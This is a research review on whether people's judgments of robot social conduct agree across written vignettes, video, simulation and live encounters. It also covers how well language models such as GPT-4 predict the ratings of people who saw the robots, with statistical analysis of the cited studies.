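A person who wants to get past two others usually shows this beforehand by looking at the gap or slowing down. Film animators use similar cues to show what a drawn character is about to do. They may add a small preparation, such as reaching back before a throw, or make a movement start and end slowly. Schulz, Torresen and Herstad (2018), in *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies*, reviewed 27 articles that tried such techniques on robots. They conclude that these improved people's view of the robots and their understanding of what the robots meant to do.

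The conclusion needs some caution because the review accepted pilot studies and informal trials. Still, it gives a reason to expect a robot that turns towards the gap and eases into motion to make a better impression than one that starts with a jerk, even though both pass between the same two people.

A robot's motion can be smooth without being easy to read. Schulz and colleagues mention work by Dragan and colleagues that distinguishes predictable from legible motion. A predictable path is the one people expect once they know the goal, while a legible path lets them work out the goal early. In the corridor, the direct route may be predictable to someone who knows the robot is going to the kitchen. The two speakers don't know that, and they might see sooner which side to clear if the robot took a slightly exaggerated curve.

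Speech can change how people respond to a robot's movement, but not always in the same direction. Hoffmann and Krämer report that Chen and colleagues had a mechanical-looking robot touch people lying in bed as if they were patients. A warning such as "I am going to rub your arm" made people more aroused and more inclined to reject the touch. In a later experiment, the humanoid robot Pepper touched participants in a similar hospital set-up. They felt safer and more comfortable, and liked the robot more, when it announced the touch. The two robots looked quite different, which may explain the opposite results, but the experiments probably differed in other ways too.

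Chen and colleagues' participants also found touch more enjoyable when its stated purpose was to clean the skin than when it had no clear purpose. A vignette can easily convey that purpose, but a silent video might not.

A robot's touch doesn't always affect people. Hoffmann and Krämer cite experiments by Willemse and colleagues in which a humanoid robot touched people's shoulders during a frightening film. The touch didn't change their ratings or heart rate, or make them more willing to donate money. A detail that a written scenario leaves out may therefore lead readers and observers to disagree, but it won't necessarily do so.

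### What readers put in the gaps

The corridor sentence doesn't give the robot's speed, but few readers would object. They imagine the robot passing in some way and rate what they imagine. Plausibly, they imagine a typical and usually competent pass, since writers tend to mention problems, such as the robot nearly running over someone's foot. Observers judge the pass they see, including any such problems.

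The account fits the models' large errors on reading in church and mumbling at the movies, but it was proposed after the results were known. It would be easy to test directly. If readers already imagine a robot that slows down near people, adding "slowing down as it reaches them" should hardly change their ratings, while adding "without slowing down" should lower them. If both additions move the ratings by similar amounts in opposite directions, readers had no particular speed in mind.

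If the account is right, the size and direction of the gap depend on the robot as much as on the vignette. People will judge a jerky robot more harshly in the corridor than on paper, and they may judge a very graceful one more favorably. A software update that improves the robot's braking changes how people judge it, even if the vignette stays the same. Agreement between a model and readers would not reveal these differences, because both sets of judgments may rest on the same assumption that the robot is competent.

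With video, researchers can change only the timing of an event by showing the same recording at two speeds. Caruso and colleagues (2016) did this in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, using surveillance footage from a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. In four experiments with 1,610 people, slow motion could make the act seem more intentional. This was partly because it felt as if the person had had more time to act, even when viewers knew how much time had really passed.

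Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that viewers of the crime footage rated the time the gunman had to assess the situation at 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a simulation of 1,000 juries, slow motion raised the number that unanimously found intent to kill from 39 to 150. In another four experiments, with 2,737 people, letting viewers watch both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it.

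Slow motion doesn't always make an act look more deliberate. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, object that the American football experiment used a single clip and viewers without special expertise. They showed 60 incidents to 80 elite English football officials, either in real time or at a quarter of the speed. The officials called the contact deliberate in 56.3% of real-time judgments and 53.8% of slow-motion ones. This small difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Slow motion did lead the officials to judge yellow-card offences less severe and red-card offences more severe, which made the two easier to tell apart.

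*The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that slow motion increased the odds of a more severe card, which is closer to Caruso and colleagues' result. So expertise alone can't explain the disagreement. The range of incidents and the editing might also matter. All of Mather and Breivik's clips lasted six seconds, so the slow ones showed less of the build-up.

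Slowing down a video differs from filming a slow robot, because it also slows the people around the robot. But the playback experiments show that apparent timing can change the intent people see in an event even when the outcome stays the same. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality to Figures With Different Types of Movements?* cites an earlier finding that animals, robots and animated figures seem more likely to have a mind when they move at about the speed of a person. Two speakers might therefore think that a robot moving at about a person's speed pushed through on purpose, and that a much slower or faster one failed to notice them. Researchers who film robots should leave the playback speed alone, even when the robot is tediously slow.

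The gap also limits how well any rating of the text can do. Suppose that observers rate several executions of each action. Some of the variance in their average ratings lies between actions, and the rest lies between executions of the same action. Call the second part's share of the total *d*, for dependence on execution. A text that names only the action gets the same rating whichever execution follows, so the best it can do is match the average for each action. Its correlation with the observers' ratings of the individual executions then cannot exceed

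r_max = √(1 − d).

If execution accounts for 20% of the variance, the limit is 0.89; at 50% it is 0.71, and at 80% it is 0.45. A better model can't raise the limit, because the text doesn't include how the action was executed. The value of *d* depends on which executions are in the set. A few absurd ones will inflate it, so the set should contain only executions the robot might really produce. A study that films each action only once can't estimate *d*.

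### When the action is enough

For some norms, *d* should be close to zero. If a hospital robot tells a visitor about another patient's diagnosis, the harm is that the visitor now knows it, even if the robot waited for a pause, kept a polite distance and spoke in a pleasant voice. The same goes for recording someone without permission, because the robot's manner doesn't change whether the person consented. One could argue that most norms worth testing are of this kind and that speed and gesture are minor refinements.

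Some evidence suggests that people's judgments don't depend entirely on the details a written scenario leaves out. In the football experiment, officials' judgments of intent rose clearly with how severe the on-field referee had judged the incident to be, while playback speed had no consistent effect. Nearly half the people who noticed a language model's delay thought it unimportant. GPT-4's judgments also closely matched those of people who watched the robot videos, which would be hard to explain if everything depended on details missing from its text, although the writer of that text had seen the videos.

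Part of the apparent stability may come from the rating scale. If an act already gets 1 out of 7 in its most polite version, a rude version can't score lower. Observers might still react more strongly to it, but the ratings wouldn't show this.

How a robot does something can also determine what it has done. Suppose a vignette says "the robot tells the patient his new dose" and the ward has four beds. This is ordinary care if the robot speaks quietly at the bedside, but if it speaks at full volume from the door, it also tells three other patients. A reader may never think of privacy, because the vignette seems to be about giving information. Going through the features that the text leaves open, such as volume and distance, catches this kind of case because it shows that the sentence also fits a version that violates the patient's privacy.

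The sorting below is based on the idea that how a robot carries out an action should matter little when a norm protects information, consent or a fair order, and a great deal when the norm protects people's attention, space or bodies. Most of the sorting is a hypothesis, and the last column lists any evidence.

| Norm for the robot | Expected effect of execution | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
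| Keep a patient's data from visitors | Very small | The harm lies in what the visitor learns | Hypothesis |
| Ask before recording someone | Small | The person has agreed or has not | Hypothesis |
| Serve people in the order they came | Small | The order is plain, though hesitation can look like skipping someone | Hypothesis |
| Refuse an improper order | Medium | The order decides whether to refuse, and tone affects how people take it | Hypothesis |
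| Answer when someone speaks to you | Medium to large | A late answer can look like thought or like a fault | Shiwa and colleagues on preferred delay; mixed results for fillers |
| Do not interrupt a conversation | Large | A pause and the middle of a sentence are seconds apart | Hypothesis; Bu and colleagues show only that experts agree on the moment |
| Leave people enough room when passing | Very large | The norm is about distance and speed | Hypothesis for passing robots |
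| Touch people only in ways they welcome | Very large | Speed, force and warning change how touch feels | Experiments that Hoffmann and Krämer ran or describe, with mixed results |

A robot that filters its acts by their written descriptions will probably do best on the norms in the top rows. After it rules out the acts that break those norms, most of its remaining choices are about when to speak, how close to drive and whether to touch. A good agreement score over all eight norms could come largely from the top rows and be a poor guide to those remaining choices. Before relying on such a score, a team should count how many of its vignettes belong in the bottom four rows, and film several executions of those first.

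## Do people judge the same robot conduct alike in text, on video and in person?

If readers picture a smoother robot than the real one, their ratings should differ from those of people who see it. Few researchers have checked this directly, because most comparisons of media start with photographs or video and leave out text. They therefore cover only part of link 2, the step from reading about a robot to watching it or sharing a room with it.

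### Text, video and live interaction

In *Effect of scenario media on elder adults' evaluation of human-robot interaction*, Xu, Ng and colleagues (2013) presented scenarios with a social robot to older adults as text, video and live interaction, keeping the content similar. The medium affected several aspects of participants' acceptance of the robot. They also pointed out more design problems when the medium was closer to real interaction. In later experiments, the group added interactive video and again found that the medium affected acceptance and attitudes.

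The extra design problems are consistent with readers assuming that the robot is competent wherever the text leaves out details. Someone who reads that a robot reminds its owner to take a tablet can't notice that it mumbles or has parked in front of the water jug. But a live robot also gives people more to comment on, including things unrelated to manners, such as a loose panel. So the finding suggests that readers miss problems, but not that readers and observers would rank the robot's acts differently.

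### Equal averages and equal rankings

The order in which people rank acts matters most when a robot has to choose between them. In an invented example, people who read about a robot passing between two people talking in a corridor rate it 6 out of 7 if it asks to pass and 2 if it passes silently. The two people in the corridor give 3 to the robot that asks, because it interrupts them, and 5 to the silent one, because it is gone in a second. Both groups average 4, so comparing the averages would show no effect of the medium. But a robot that followed the readers' ratings would ask to pass, which the people in the corridor like less.

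If the speakers gave 5 and 1 instead, their average would be one point below the readers', but the robot would choose as the speakers wished.

A formula separates the two cases. The average rating of act *a* in medium *m* is

y_am = μ + α_a + β_m + γ_am

where μ is the overall average and α_a is how much better or worse than average people judge the act across all media. The term β_m is how much the medium raises or lowers ratings in general, and γ_am is how much it favors or harms this act in particular. Differences in β move all the acts together and leave their order alone. Differences in γ can change the order if they are larger than the gaps between the acts.

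A researcher who shows a single scene in two media can measure only the combined difference in β and γ for that scene. Finding no difference is only weak evidence about another scene. To learn whether acts keep the same order across media, the researcher needs to have several acts judged in both.

### Acts that people judged live and on video

*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) comes closest to such a test. A robot brought a TV remote control to a seated person from the front, the left or the right. It drove at 0.4 metres per second, slowed to 0.25 within the last metre and stopped about half a metre away. Fifteen people judged the approaches both live and on video, and half started with the video. The video included shots from the chair, so viewers saw the robot come towards them.

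Of the 13 people with usable answers, 11 liked the frontal approach least when they sat in the chair in person, and 11 of 13 liked it least on video. The researchers had expected people to prefer this approach because it keeps the robot in full view. They had formed that expectation by thinking the scene through, roughly as a reader of a vignette has to do, and in this case video was enough to correct it.

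The group's favorites also matched. In the live trials, seven people liked the approach from the right most, six the left and one the front, and the totals on video were the same. But only 8 of these 14 people chose the same direction both times, and the other six changed their minds in ways that cancelled out. The published counts also allow a correction for chance with Cohen's kappa:

| Question | Same answer live and on video | Cohen's kappa |
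|---|---|---|
| Which direction did you like most? | 8 of 14 (57%) | 0.24 |
| Which direction did you like least? | 11 of 13 (85%) | 0.41 |
| Was the speed too slow, about right or too fast? | 13 of 15 (87%) | 0.75 |

Much of the 85% agreement between live and video answers would occur by chance. Nearly everyone named the front in both media, so matching one person's live answer with a random person's video answer would give 74% agreement. Woods and colleagues found no significant difference in preferences between the media, but their test checks only whether more people switch one way than the other. Two people switched from left to right and two from right to left, which the test counts as no change.

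Woods and colleagues attribute the switching to weak preferences between left and right, and they are probably correct. Someone who doesn't much care which side the robot comes from may well answer differently the second time, even in the same medium. Answers about speed matched well between the two versions, but answers about whether the robot stopped too close, too far away or about right matched less well, with 60% to 80% agreement depending on the robot's direction of approach. This may be because distance is harder to judge on a flat screen, though with 15 people the difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing one version just before the other may also have made people's answers more consistent.

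A follow-up with 42 people added more directions and more settings. According to the summary by Walters, Lohse and colleagues in *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*, live and video trials agreed closely on which approaches people liked and disliked. People strongly disliked a frontal approach when they were sitting or had their back to a wall, and preferred the robot to come from the front left or front right. People standing in an open space found the frontal approach acceptable. This is the best evidence that people rank a robot's acts in the same order on video and in person, because the two media agreed across settings as well as directions. Still, Walters and colleagues expect video to become less suitable the more the person and the robot have to respond to each other. In these trials the robot approached and the person mostly stayed put, whereas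 the corridor speakers have to move.

Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Real HRI*, tested a scene where the person has to do something. A four-legged robot stands at the entrance to a building and needs somebody to press the button that opens the door. The team filmed four versions from the passer-by's point of view, and 385 people watched all four online. They rated how socially intelligent the robot seemed, and how far they would have responded as the person in the video did:

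| What the robot does at the door | Social intelligence | Would have responded the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 3.15 | 3.37 |
| Looks at the person, then at the door | 3.60 | 3.70 |
| Asks for help | 3.61 | 4.28 |
| Looks and asks | 3.83 | 4.38 |

The team then repeated two of the conditions with 26 people at a real entrance and reported that the results confirmed those from the video. This is encouraging, but with only two behaviors, the order would match by chance half the time. The table also shows why the order depends on the question, since looking and asking are practically tied on social intelligence but far apart on whether people would have helped.

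He, Chan and colleagues (2023) also studied gaze in *Robot Gaze During Autonomous Navigation and its Effect on Social Presence*. They had 36 people walk past a robot in a hallway and showed simulated videos of the same scenarios to 233 others. The robot looked along its own path, at the nearest person or straight ahead. People generally preferred it to look at the person when their paths crossed, but this preference was weaker in scenarios with less interaction, which a study with a single hallway scenario could not have shown. Because the videos were simulated, any disagreement between the two groups could have come from the simulated robot as well as from watching on a screen.

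### One scene in four media

The most controlled comparison of averages comes from a museum in Austria. *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality, 3D and 2D* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021) used Roboy, a robot 1.2 metres tall that looks like a child. Roboy sat on a stool and talked to an actor for nearly four and a half minutes about appointments, web searches and a birthday present. One group of visitors watched this live, and three others saw a recording of the same script on an ordinary screen, on a 3D screen or through a virtual reality headset. The cameras stood where the live viewers' heads would have been.

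People rated the live scene as much more immediate than the ordinary video (4.88 against 3.43 on a seven-point scale). Yet the medium had no significant effect on how eerie or likable they found Roboy, or on whether they would want to buy such a robot. This suggests that a robot can feel much more immediate without people liking it any more or less.

Ratings of how humanlike Roboy seemed did vary, averaging 3.53 live, 3.30 in 3D, 3.11 on the ordinary screen and 2.91 in virtual reality. Only the difference between live and virtual reality was significant. We therefore can't assume that each step from text towards reality brings ratings closer to the live ones.

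Mara and colleagues planned for medium to large effects and point out that they could have missed smaller ones. With about 30 people in each group, one medium would have had to differ from the other three by around 0.7 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Roboy stayed on its stool and interacted with the actor, so it never came near the viewers or got in their way. The result therefore supports using video for a robot that sits and chats, but is much weaker evidence for one that drives between two people.

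Movement seems to matter even when nobody is near the robot. In *A Picture Might Be Worth a Thousand Words*, Randall and Šabanović (2023) showed 599 people photos, GIFs or promotional videos of three home robots and compared their responses on nine measures, including liking, eeriness and the wish to buy. Photos gave different results from videos on every measure except how much people liked the robot's intended use. GIFs, which add movement but no sound, matched the videos on seven of the nine measures. They differed on worries about physical privacy and, for all but the most humanlike robot, on how human the robot seemed, which depended on hearing it speak.

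A still picture was enough only for judging what a robot is for, which a vignette can state in a sentence. However, the videos were promotional, so some of the gap between photos and videos may come from the explanation and sales pitch they added. Randall and Šabanović also compared whole robots rather than individual acts. People might agree across media that one robot is creepier than another and still disagree about which of a robot's acts are rude.

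### Taking part and watching

Mara and colleagues' participants all watched the interaction without taking part, whereas *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) varied whether people took part. The study had four groups of 40 participants. One group met a wheeled robot in a laboratory, and another steered a figure around a simulated copy of that laboratory. The other two groups watched recordings of those sessions, each person seeing one participant's session. The recordings from the real laboratory came from a camera on the participant's chest.

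In the first of two tasks, participants followed the robot around obstacles. In the second, the robot led them to four pictures, some supposedly fakes, and asked them to count objects in each. It moved away while they counted and came back when they had finished, so person and robot repeatedly had to find each other and adjust their positions.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | In person | Video of the real robot | Video minus in person |
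|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, following | 4.65 | 5.05 | +0.40 (p = 0.05) |
| Competence, pictures | 5.59 | about 5.29 | about −0.30 (not significant) |
| Discomfort, pictures | 2.06 | 1.71 | −0.35 (p = 0.06) |

(The 5.29 follows from the published average of 5.20 for both video groups and 5.11 for the video of the simulation.)

People who watched the robot lead somebody else rated it more competent than people who had to follow it did. In the picture task the difference was reversed, with the two interactive groups together rating the robot significantly more competent than viewers did (5.56 against 5.20). No single correction for video would therefore have worked for both tasks. In the formula above, this reversal would be a difference in γ. However, Tsoi and colleagues analysed the tasks separately, so they did not test whether the reversal could be due to chance.

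The discomfort result is the most concerning one for anyone planning to put a robot in a corridor. Overall, discomfort did not differ significantly between the real and simulated laboratories, or between people who took part and people who watched. But in the picture task, people in the room with the robot reported 0.35 points more discomfort than people who watched the video. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.7, so video may make no difference or may understate discomfort by more than half a point.

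The simulation changed the ratings in other ways. For the following task, people rated the robot as more competent in the real laboratory than in the simulated one (4.85 against 4.55). However, participants who met the real robot rated its ability to understand people lower, at 2.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.60 among those who dealt with the simulated one. A simulated study could therefore make a robot seem less competent, but better at understanding people, than it would seem in person.

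Several features of the experiment make it hard to isolate the effect of medium. The in-person participants came through flyers or word of mouth, and everyone else came from an online platform. The videos had captions but no sound, so viewers could not hear any motor noise. The paper also compares the in-person group with each of the other three groups on four scales for each of two tasks. Four of these 24 comparisons were significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about one.

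Tsoi and colleagues call most of the differences small. For competence and discomfort, they report values of Cohen's *d*, the gap in standard deviations, between 0.21 and 0.24 when comparing other groups with the in-person group. Their test statistics imply values about twice as large, because with groups of 40 a gap must be around 0.44 standard deviations to reach p = 0.05. Gaps of that size matter, and a study like the one with Roboy would often miss them.

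They recommend interactive simulation over video as a substitute for a real encounter, but the evidence for this is mixed. Ratings of competence and discomfort did not differ significantly between the simulated and the real encounter, whereas ratings of understanding people did, and by more than any others. A robot's physical presence can affect people's behavior as well as their ratings, as in the experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, which compared a robot in the room with one on a live video feed.

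### Where the viewer stands

A video also fixes the position from which people see the robot. Chan, Hauser and Modak (2025), in *Shaping Perceptions of Robots With Video Vantages*, compared videos of robots driving along hallways and using gaze cues. Some videos showed the view of an onlooker, and others showed the view of the person meeting the robot. Viewers consistently judged the robot more socially intelligent when they saw it from the onlooker's position. Both versions were videos, so the difference can't come from the medium. A team that films its corridor scene from the end of the hall may therefore get more favorable ratings than one that films from where the speakers stand.

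*Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used virtual reality to show 24 people the same robot paths from three positions. Two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other, and the robot drove through them. Participants saw this from above, as the pedestrian the robot passed at 0.95 metres, or as the one it passed at about 2.5 metres. Engineers commonly use the view from above when they design and check a robot's paths.

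The robot passed in three ways. In the first, it followed a smooth path produced by a standard planning method. In the second, a program trained in simulation made it change lanes earlier. In the third, it followed the trained program's path but slowed to 60% of its usual speed to nod towards the participant. People used seven-point scales to rate the robot's sociability (how warm, trustworthy, likable and friendly it was) and disturbance (how scary, creepy, uncanny and weird it was).

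| View | Smooth path | Earlier lane change | Earlier lane change with nod |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sociability* | | | |
| From above | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Far pedestrian | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.71 |
| Near pedestrian | 3.15 | 3.50 | 4.48 |
| *Disturbance* | | | |
| From above | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.07 |
| Far pedestrian | 2.29 | 1.92 | 2.47 |
| Near pedestrian | 2.80 | 2.51 | 2.91 |

Across the three ways of passing, viewers rated the robot about half a point more disturbing from the near pedestrian's view than from either of the other views, and both differences were significant. The nod raised sociability ratings by nearly a full point from the near pedestrian's view but made no difference from above.

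The disturbance ranking may also have changed with viewpoint. The nodding robot was rated the least disturbing of the three when seen from above and the most disturbing from both pedestrians' positions. People may find a robot that slows down and bows its head at them both friendly and slightly odd. But the nod had no significant effect on disturbance from either pedestrian's position, so with 24 people the reversal may be noise. Of the two paths without a nod, the smooth one was rated more disturbing from all three positions.

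These results may help to explain why studies comparing media disagree. Mara and colleagues had people observe the interaction from outside in every medium and found hardly any differences. In Tsoi and colleagues' study, the video groups watched someone else's encounter, so they differed from the in-person group in point of view as well as medium, and some of their ratings differed. Woods and colleagues compared taking part in person with watching a video and found fair agreement, but their video showed the scene from the participant's seat for part of the time. The medium may therefore matter less than whether the robot is interacting with you. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different robots, tasks and questions.

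Text makes this problem worse because a vignette often leaves the reader's position unclear. Given "The robot passes between two people who are talking", some readers could imagine being one of the two people and others could imagine watching them, and an average of their ratings would then mix the two perspectives. Writing "passes between you and a colleague" makes the position clear, though it can't make the reader feel how close the robot gets.

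### How much the null results can support

A small study can easily miss a difference that exists, so the many findings of "no significant difference" do not prove that researchers can use video and simulation instead of a real robot. Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) discuss this problem in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*. They had 29 people assemble objects together with a robot arm, either in a laboratory or in a browser simulation. Answers to six questions about perceived safety and trust did not differ significantly between the two settings. The difference came closest to significance (p = 0.07) on the question of whether the robot's movement made people uncomfortable.

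Hümmer and colleagues consider 29 people sufficient because that is typical of laboratory studies in their field. With about 15 people in each group, however, a study can reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more. They acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that people perceived the two situations identically.

Showing that two media give nearly the same ratings requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say half a point. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction, which they do if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. In Tsoi and colleagues' picture task, the interval for discomfort runs from about 0.05 to 0.65, so the data don't show that the ratings are equivalent,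 and the usual test doesn't show a significant difference either.

Hümmer and colleagues did not run an equivalence test because they knew of no sound way to set the limit for their measures. For a robot that uses a cut-off score to filter its acts, half a point can serve as the limit if most acts score at least that far from the cut-off, because a smaller error will then change few decisions. With that limit and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a study would need about 100 people in each medium to have an 80% chance of passing the test when the true difference is zero. Mara and colleagues had about 30 per medium and Tsoi and colleagues had 40.

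In *Investigating the Validity of Online Robot Evaluations*, Babel, Asenbauer and colleagues (2021) had 29 people judge three commercial service robots online and then again in a laboratory. They measured trust, fear and the intention to use the robots. Testing the same people twice removes differences between groups, which can make a small sample more informative. Hümmer and colleagues cite the results as consistent between the two settings. But everyone did the online session first, so some of the consistency may come from people remembering their earlier answers.

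Despite the small samples, these null results make very large shifts in the average rating unlikely, at least for calm scenes with a well-behaved robot. If video regularly changed ratings by two points out of seven, the change would have shown up even in samples this small. Differences of about half a point remain possible, and in the invented corridor example from earlier, that is more than enough to move the apologising robot across a cut-off of 4.

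### Which studies say anything about ranking

Even a large study that passed an equivalence test would settle only the averages. A team that wants to know whether readers and observers rank acts alike has much less to go on:

| Study | What varied | Conduct or robots compared | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Ng and colleagues | Text, video, live | Scenarios with similar content | Levels of acceptance, number of design problems |
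| Woods and colleagues | Video, live | Three approach directions | Most and least liked direction |
| Follow-up in Walters and colleagues | Video, live | Several directions in four settings | Liked and disliked directions |
| Hauser and colleagues | Video, live | Four behaviors on video, two live | Order of one pair |
| He and colleagues | Simulated video, live | Three kinds of gaze in three hallway scenarios | Preferred gaze in each scenario |
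| Mara and colleagues | Three kinds of recording, live | One conversation | Averages |
| Randall and Šabanović | Photo, GIF, video | Three robots | Averages |
| Tsoi and colleagues | Video, simulation, live | Two tasks, analysed separately | Averages |
| Chan and colleagues | Two vantages on video | Hallway driving with gaze cues | Averages |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Three views in virtual reality | Three ways of passing | Averages, from which an uncertain order can be read |
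| Hümmer and colleagues | Simulation, laboratory | One robot arm in two assembly tasks | Perceived safety and workload, order of people's own steps |

Almost all the evidence on how people rank robot acts comes from comparisons of video with live encounters, and most of it concerns the direction from which a robot should approach. Group preferences about approach direction are largely the same on video and in person. The only study in the table with a text condition reports a shift in acceptance, which may or may not change the order in which people rank the acts.

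Nobody appears to have published a correlation between readers' and observers' ratings across a set of robot acts. That correlation is needed to link a model's predictions of readers' ratings to observers' ratings. The agreement rates from the approach trials can't replace it, because they measure how often a person repeated a choice among three directions, not how closely readers' and observers' average ratings match across many acts.

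Wachowiak and colleagues have ratings from people who watched 16 robot videos, along with a written description of each scene. If other people rated the descriptions on the same questions, the correlation between the two sets of averages would give a first estimate of how well readers' judgments predict viewers' judgments. With only 16 scenes, the estimate would be rough; a correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.89. It would also apply only to people watching on a screen. Testing whether it holds for the two speakers in the corridor would still require a real robot in a corridor.

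## How well models predict the judgments of people who saw the robot

Comparing a model's ratings directly with those of people who saw the robot avoids relying on the unknown correlation between judgments from reading about a robot and judgments from seeing it. But the result depends heavily on the model's input, which may be a one-sentence description written by a person or camera images that the model has to interpret.

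### Sixteen videos and six responses

Wachowiak and colleagues used this approach in 2024 with their 16 robot videos. The viewers had rated six ways the robot could continue, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). It could apologise, explain why it acted as it did, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment.

The researchers put the same questions to five language models, with a short description of each scene in place of the video. Each prompt covered one scene and one response, and the model returned a single number. The models could not have learned the ratings in training, because the team had not yet published them. For each response, the researchers then correlated the model's ratings with people's across the scenes:

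| What the robot could do next | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Explain why it did that | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Say what is happening | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Say what it will do next | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Ask for help | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Carry on without comment | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The larger of two Llama 2 models averaged 0.42 and the smaller one averaged 0.09. An older GPT-3 model gave the same number for every scene.

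GPT-4's average correlation is impressive, but it comes from only 16 scenes. A single correlation of 0.82 over 16 items has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.94. Averaging six such correlations narrows the interval only a little, because all six use the same scenes.

Only two of the scenes show a norm violation, so the result depends mostly on how the model handled errors, failures and successes. A model that put the other 14 scenes in exactly the right order but ranked both norm violations seven places too high would still have a rank correlation of 0.81. GPT-4 made a mistake of this kind, though perhaps a smaller one. Relative to its ratings for other kinds of scene, it gave explanations of the robot's reasons too high a rating after norm violations. People who have just had to step back apparently care less about those reasons than GPT-4's ratings implied.

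The correlations are also calculated across scenes, whereas a robot has to choose between responses within one scene. On average, GPT-4 rated saying what is happening and saying what comes next 1.8 points higher than people did. Suppose people in the corridor case rate an apology 4.2 and an announcement of the robot's next move 2.9, while the model rates them 4.4 and 4.7 (invented numbers). A robot that followed the model would announce that it is going to the kitchen, even though people would rate an apology higher. The correlation for each response could still be perfect, as it was for Model A in the earlier example.

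Ratings of what the robot should say next also don't show whether people accept what it has just done. Someone may want an apology for an intrusion they consider unavoidable, and someone else may find the robot so rude that an apology makes no difference. A team deciding whether to block an action needs ratings of the action itself.

### Who does the seeing

The description of the corridor scene ends with two people "who then need to step back to make space", so GPT-4 relied on what the writer had already perceived in the scene.

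When Wachowiak and colleagues removed this help, they gave the version of GPT-4 with vision one frame for every three seconds of video, along with the dialogue. They checked that a person could still tell from these frames what was going on. The model described half of the videos correctly. For example, it recognized a robot knocking something over and a robot in front of an out-of-order sign, but it mistook an empty box for a successful grasp.

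Several of the model's mistakes were about how the robot carried out its task. When the robot moved its arm awkwardly or took an inefficient path, the model's output mentioned only that the robot eventually succeeded. The model also missed the intrusion in the corridor scene. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.57, about the same as GPT-3.5 had achieved from text.

The sparse frames may explain some of this, because speed is hard to judge from pictures three seconds apart. The team didn't report the correlation separately for the videos that the model described correctly. If it was close to 0.82 for those, the whole problem was the model's perception.

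More recent experiments also find that models do better when somebody puts the scene into words. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 30 short stories about norms such as knocking before entering and keeping one's place in a queue, then turn each story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models answered eight questions about each story, such as whether anyone had broken the norm and whether somebody scolded them for it. On average, they got 95.3% right from the text and 83.6% from the comic strips.

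Two of the researchers had agreed on the correct answers. They asked two outsiders to answer the questions for one norm each, 48 as text and 48 as pictures. One outsider matched the researchers on all 48 text questions and 46 picture questions, and the other on 47 and 46. The outsiders therefore got one or two fewer answers right out of 48 with pictures than with text, while the models got between five and six fewer. Two people are a small sample for this comparison, and the researchers suspect that some strips depicted their story poorly. The questions also mostly test whether the model understood what happened, all the characters are people, and nobody rated how acceptable anything was.

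Zhao and colleagues came closer to separating perception from judgment in their simulated scenes with unstated norms. Given only the images and the goal, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes. When the researchers added a written description of the relevant objects, people and positions, without mentioning any norm, it followed the norm in 67.1%. When they instead added five general norms from a large database, the figure rose only to 24.5%. The model's failures apparently came more from missing the relevant details of a scene than from lacking rules.

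But anyone who lists the "relevant" facts has already done part of the judging, as the writer of the corridor sentence had. For example, mentioning that a cup belongs to somebody else is a strong hint not to take it. To replace the human writer, the team trained a small model to pick out the evidence from the image and suggest a norm. With its help, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 50.2% of scenes, more than with the images alone but far fewer than with the human descriptions.

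In the café study, the model often chose a suitable action even when it had described the scene wrongly. Bu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a log of what a person in each clip did and then decide whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing. For 108 clips in which software had detected a gaze shift, 60% of the logs were correct, compared with 73% or 74% of the actions, depending on the prompting method. The actions may have scored higher partly because continuing to probe counted as correct whenever a scene was ambiguous.

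A single expert in operating such robots, who had also helped to label the recordings, judged the model's choices. The expert reviewed the model's output, including its written justifications, so a plausible justification could have made a doubtful choice look better. The people in the café, who knew whether they wanted the robot to come over, did not rate anything.

### Distances, speeds and paths

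A written description of the scene may not be enough for a model to predict people's judgments if the important details are numbers or positions. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) used language models to predict how much people would trust a robot and how appropriate they would find its behavior. Wachowiak and colleagues report that these models fell short in scenarios that required spatial and numerical reasoning.

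This matters because adding figures is the obvious way to repair a vignette. If the corridor sentence leaves out distance and speed, a team can write that the robot passes 30 centimetres from one of the speakers at 1.2 metres per second. The model then has to work out that the robot will be within arm's reach almost at once, and predict how people would feel about that. Current models calculate far better than those of 2023, so the original failures may be poor evidence of how well today's models would work out the robot's position. Predicting people's feelings takes more than better arithmetic. It requires ratings from people who experienced various speeds and distances.

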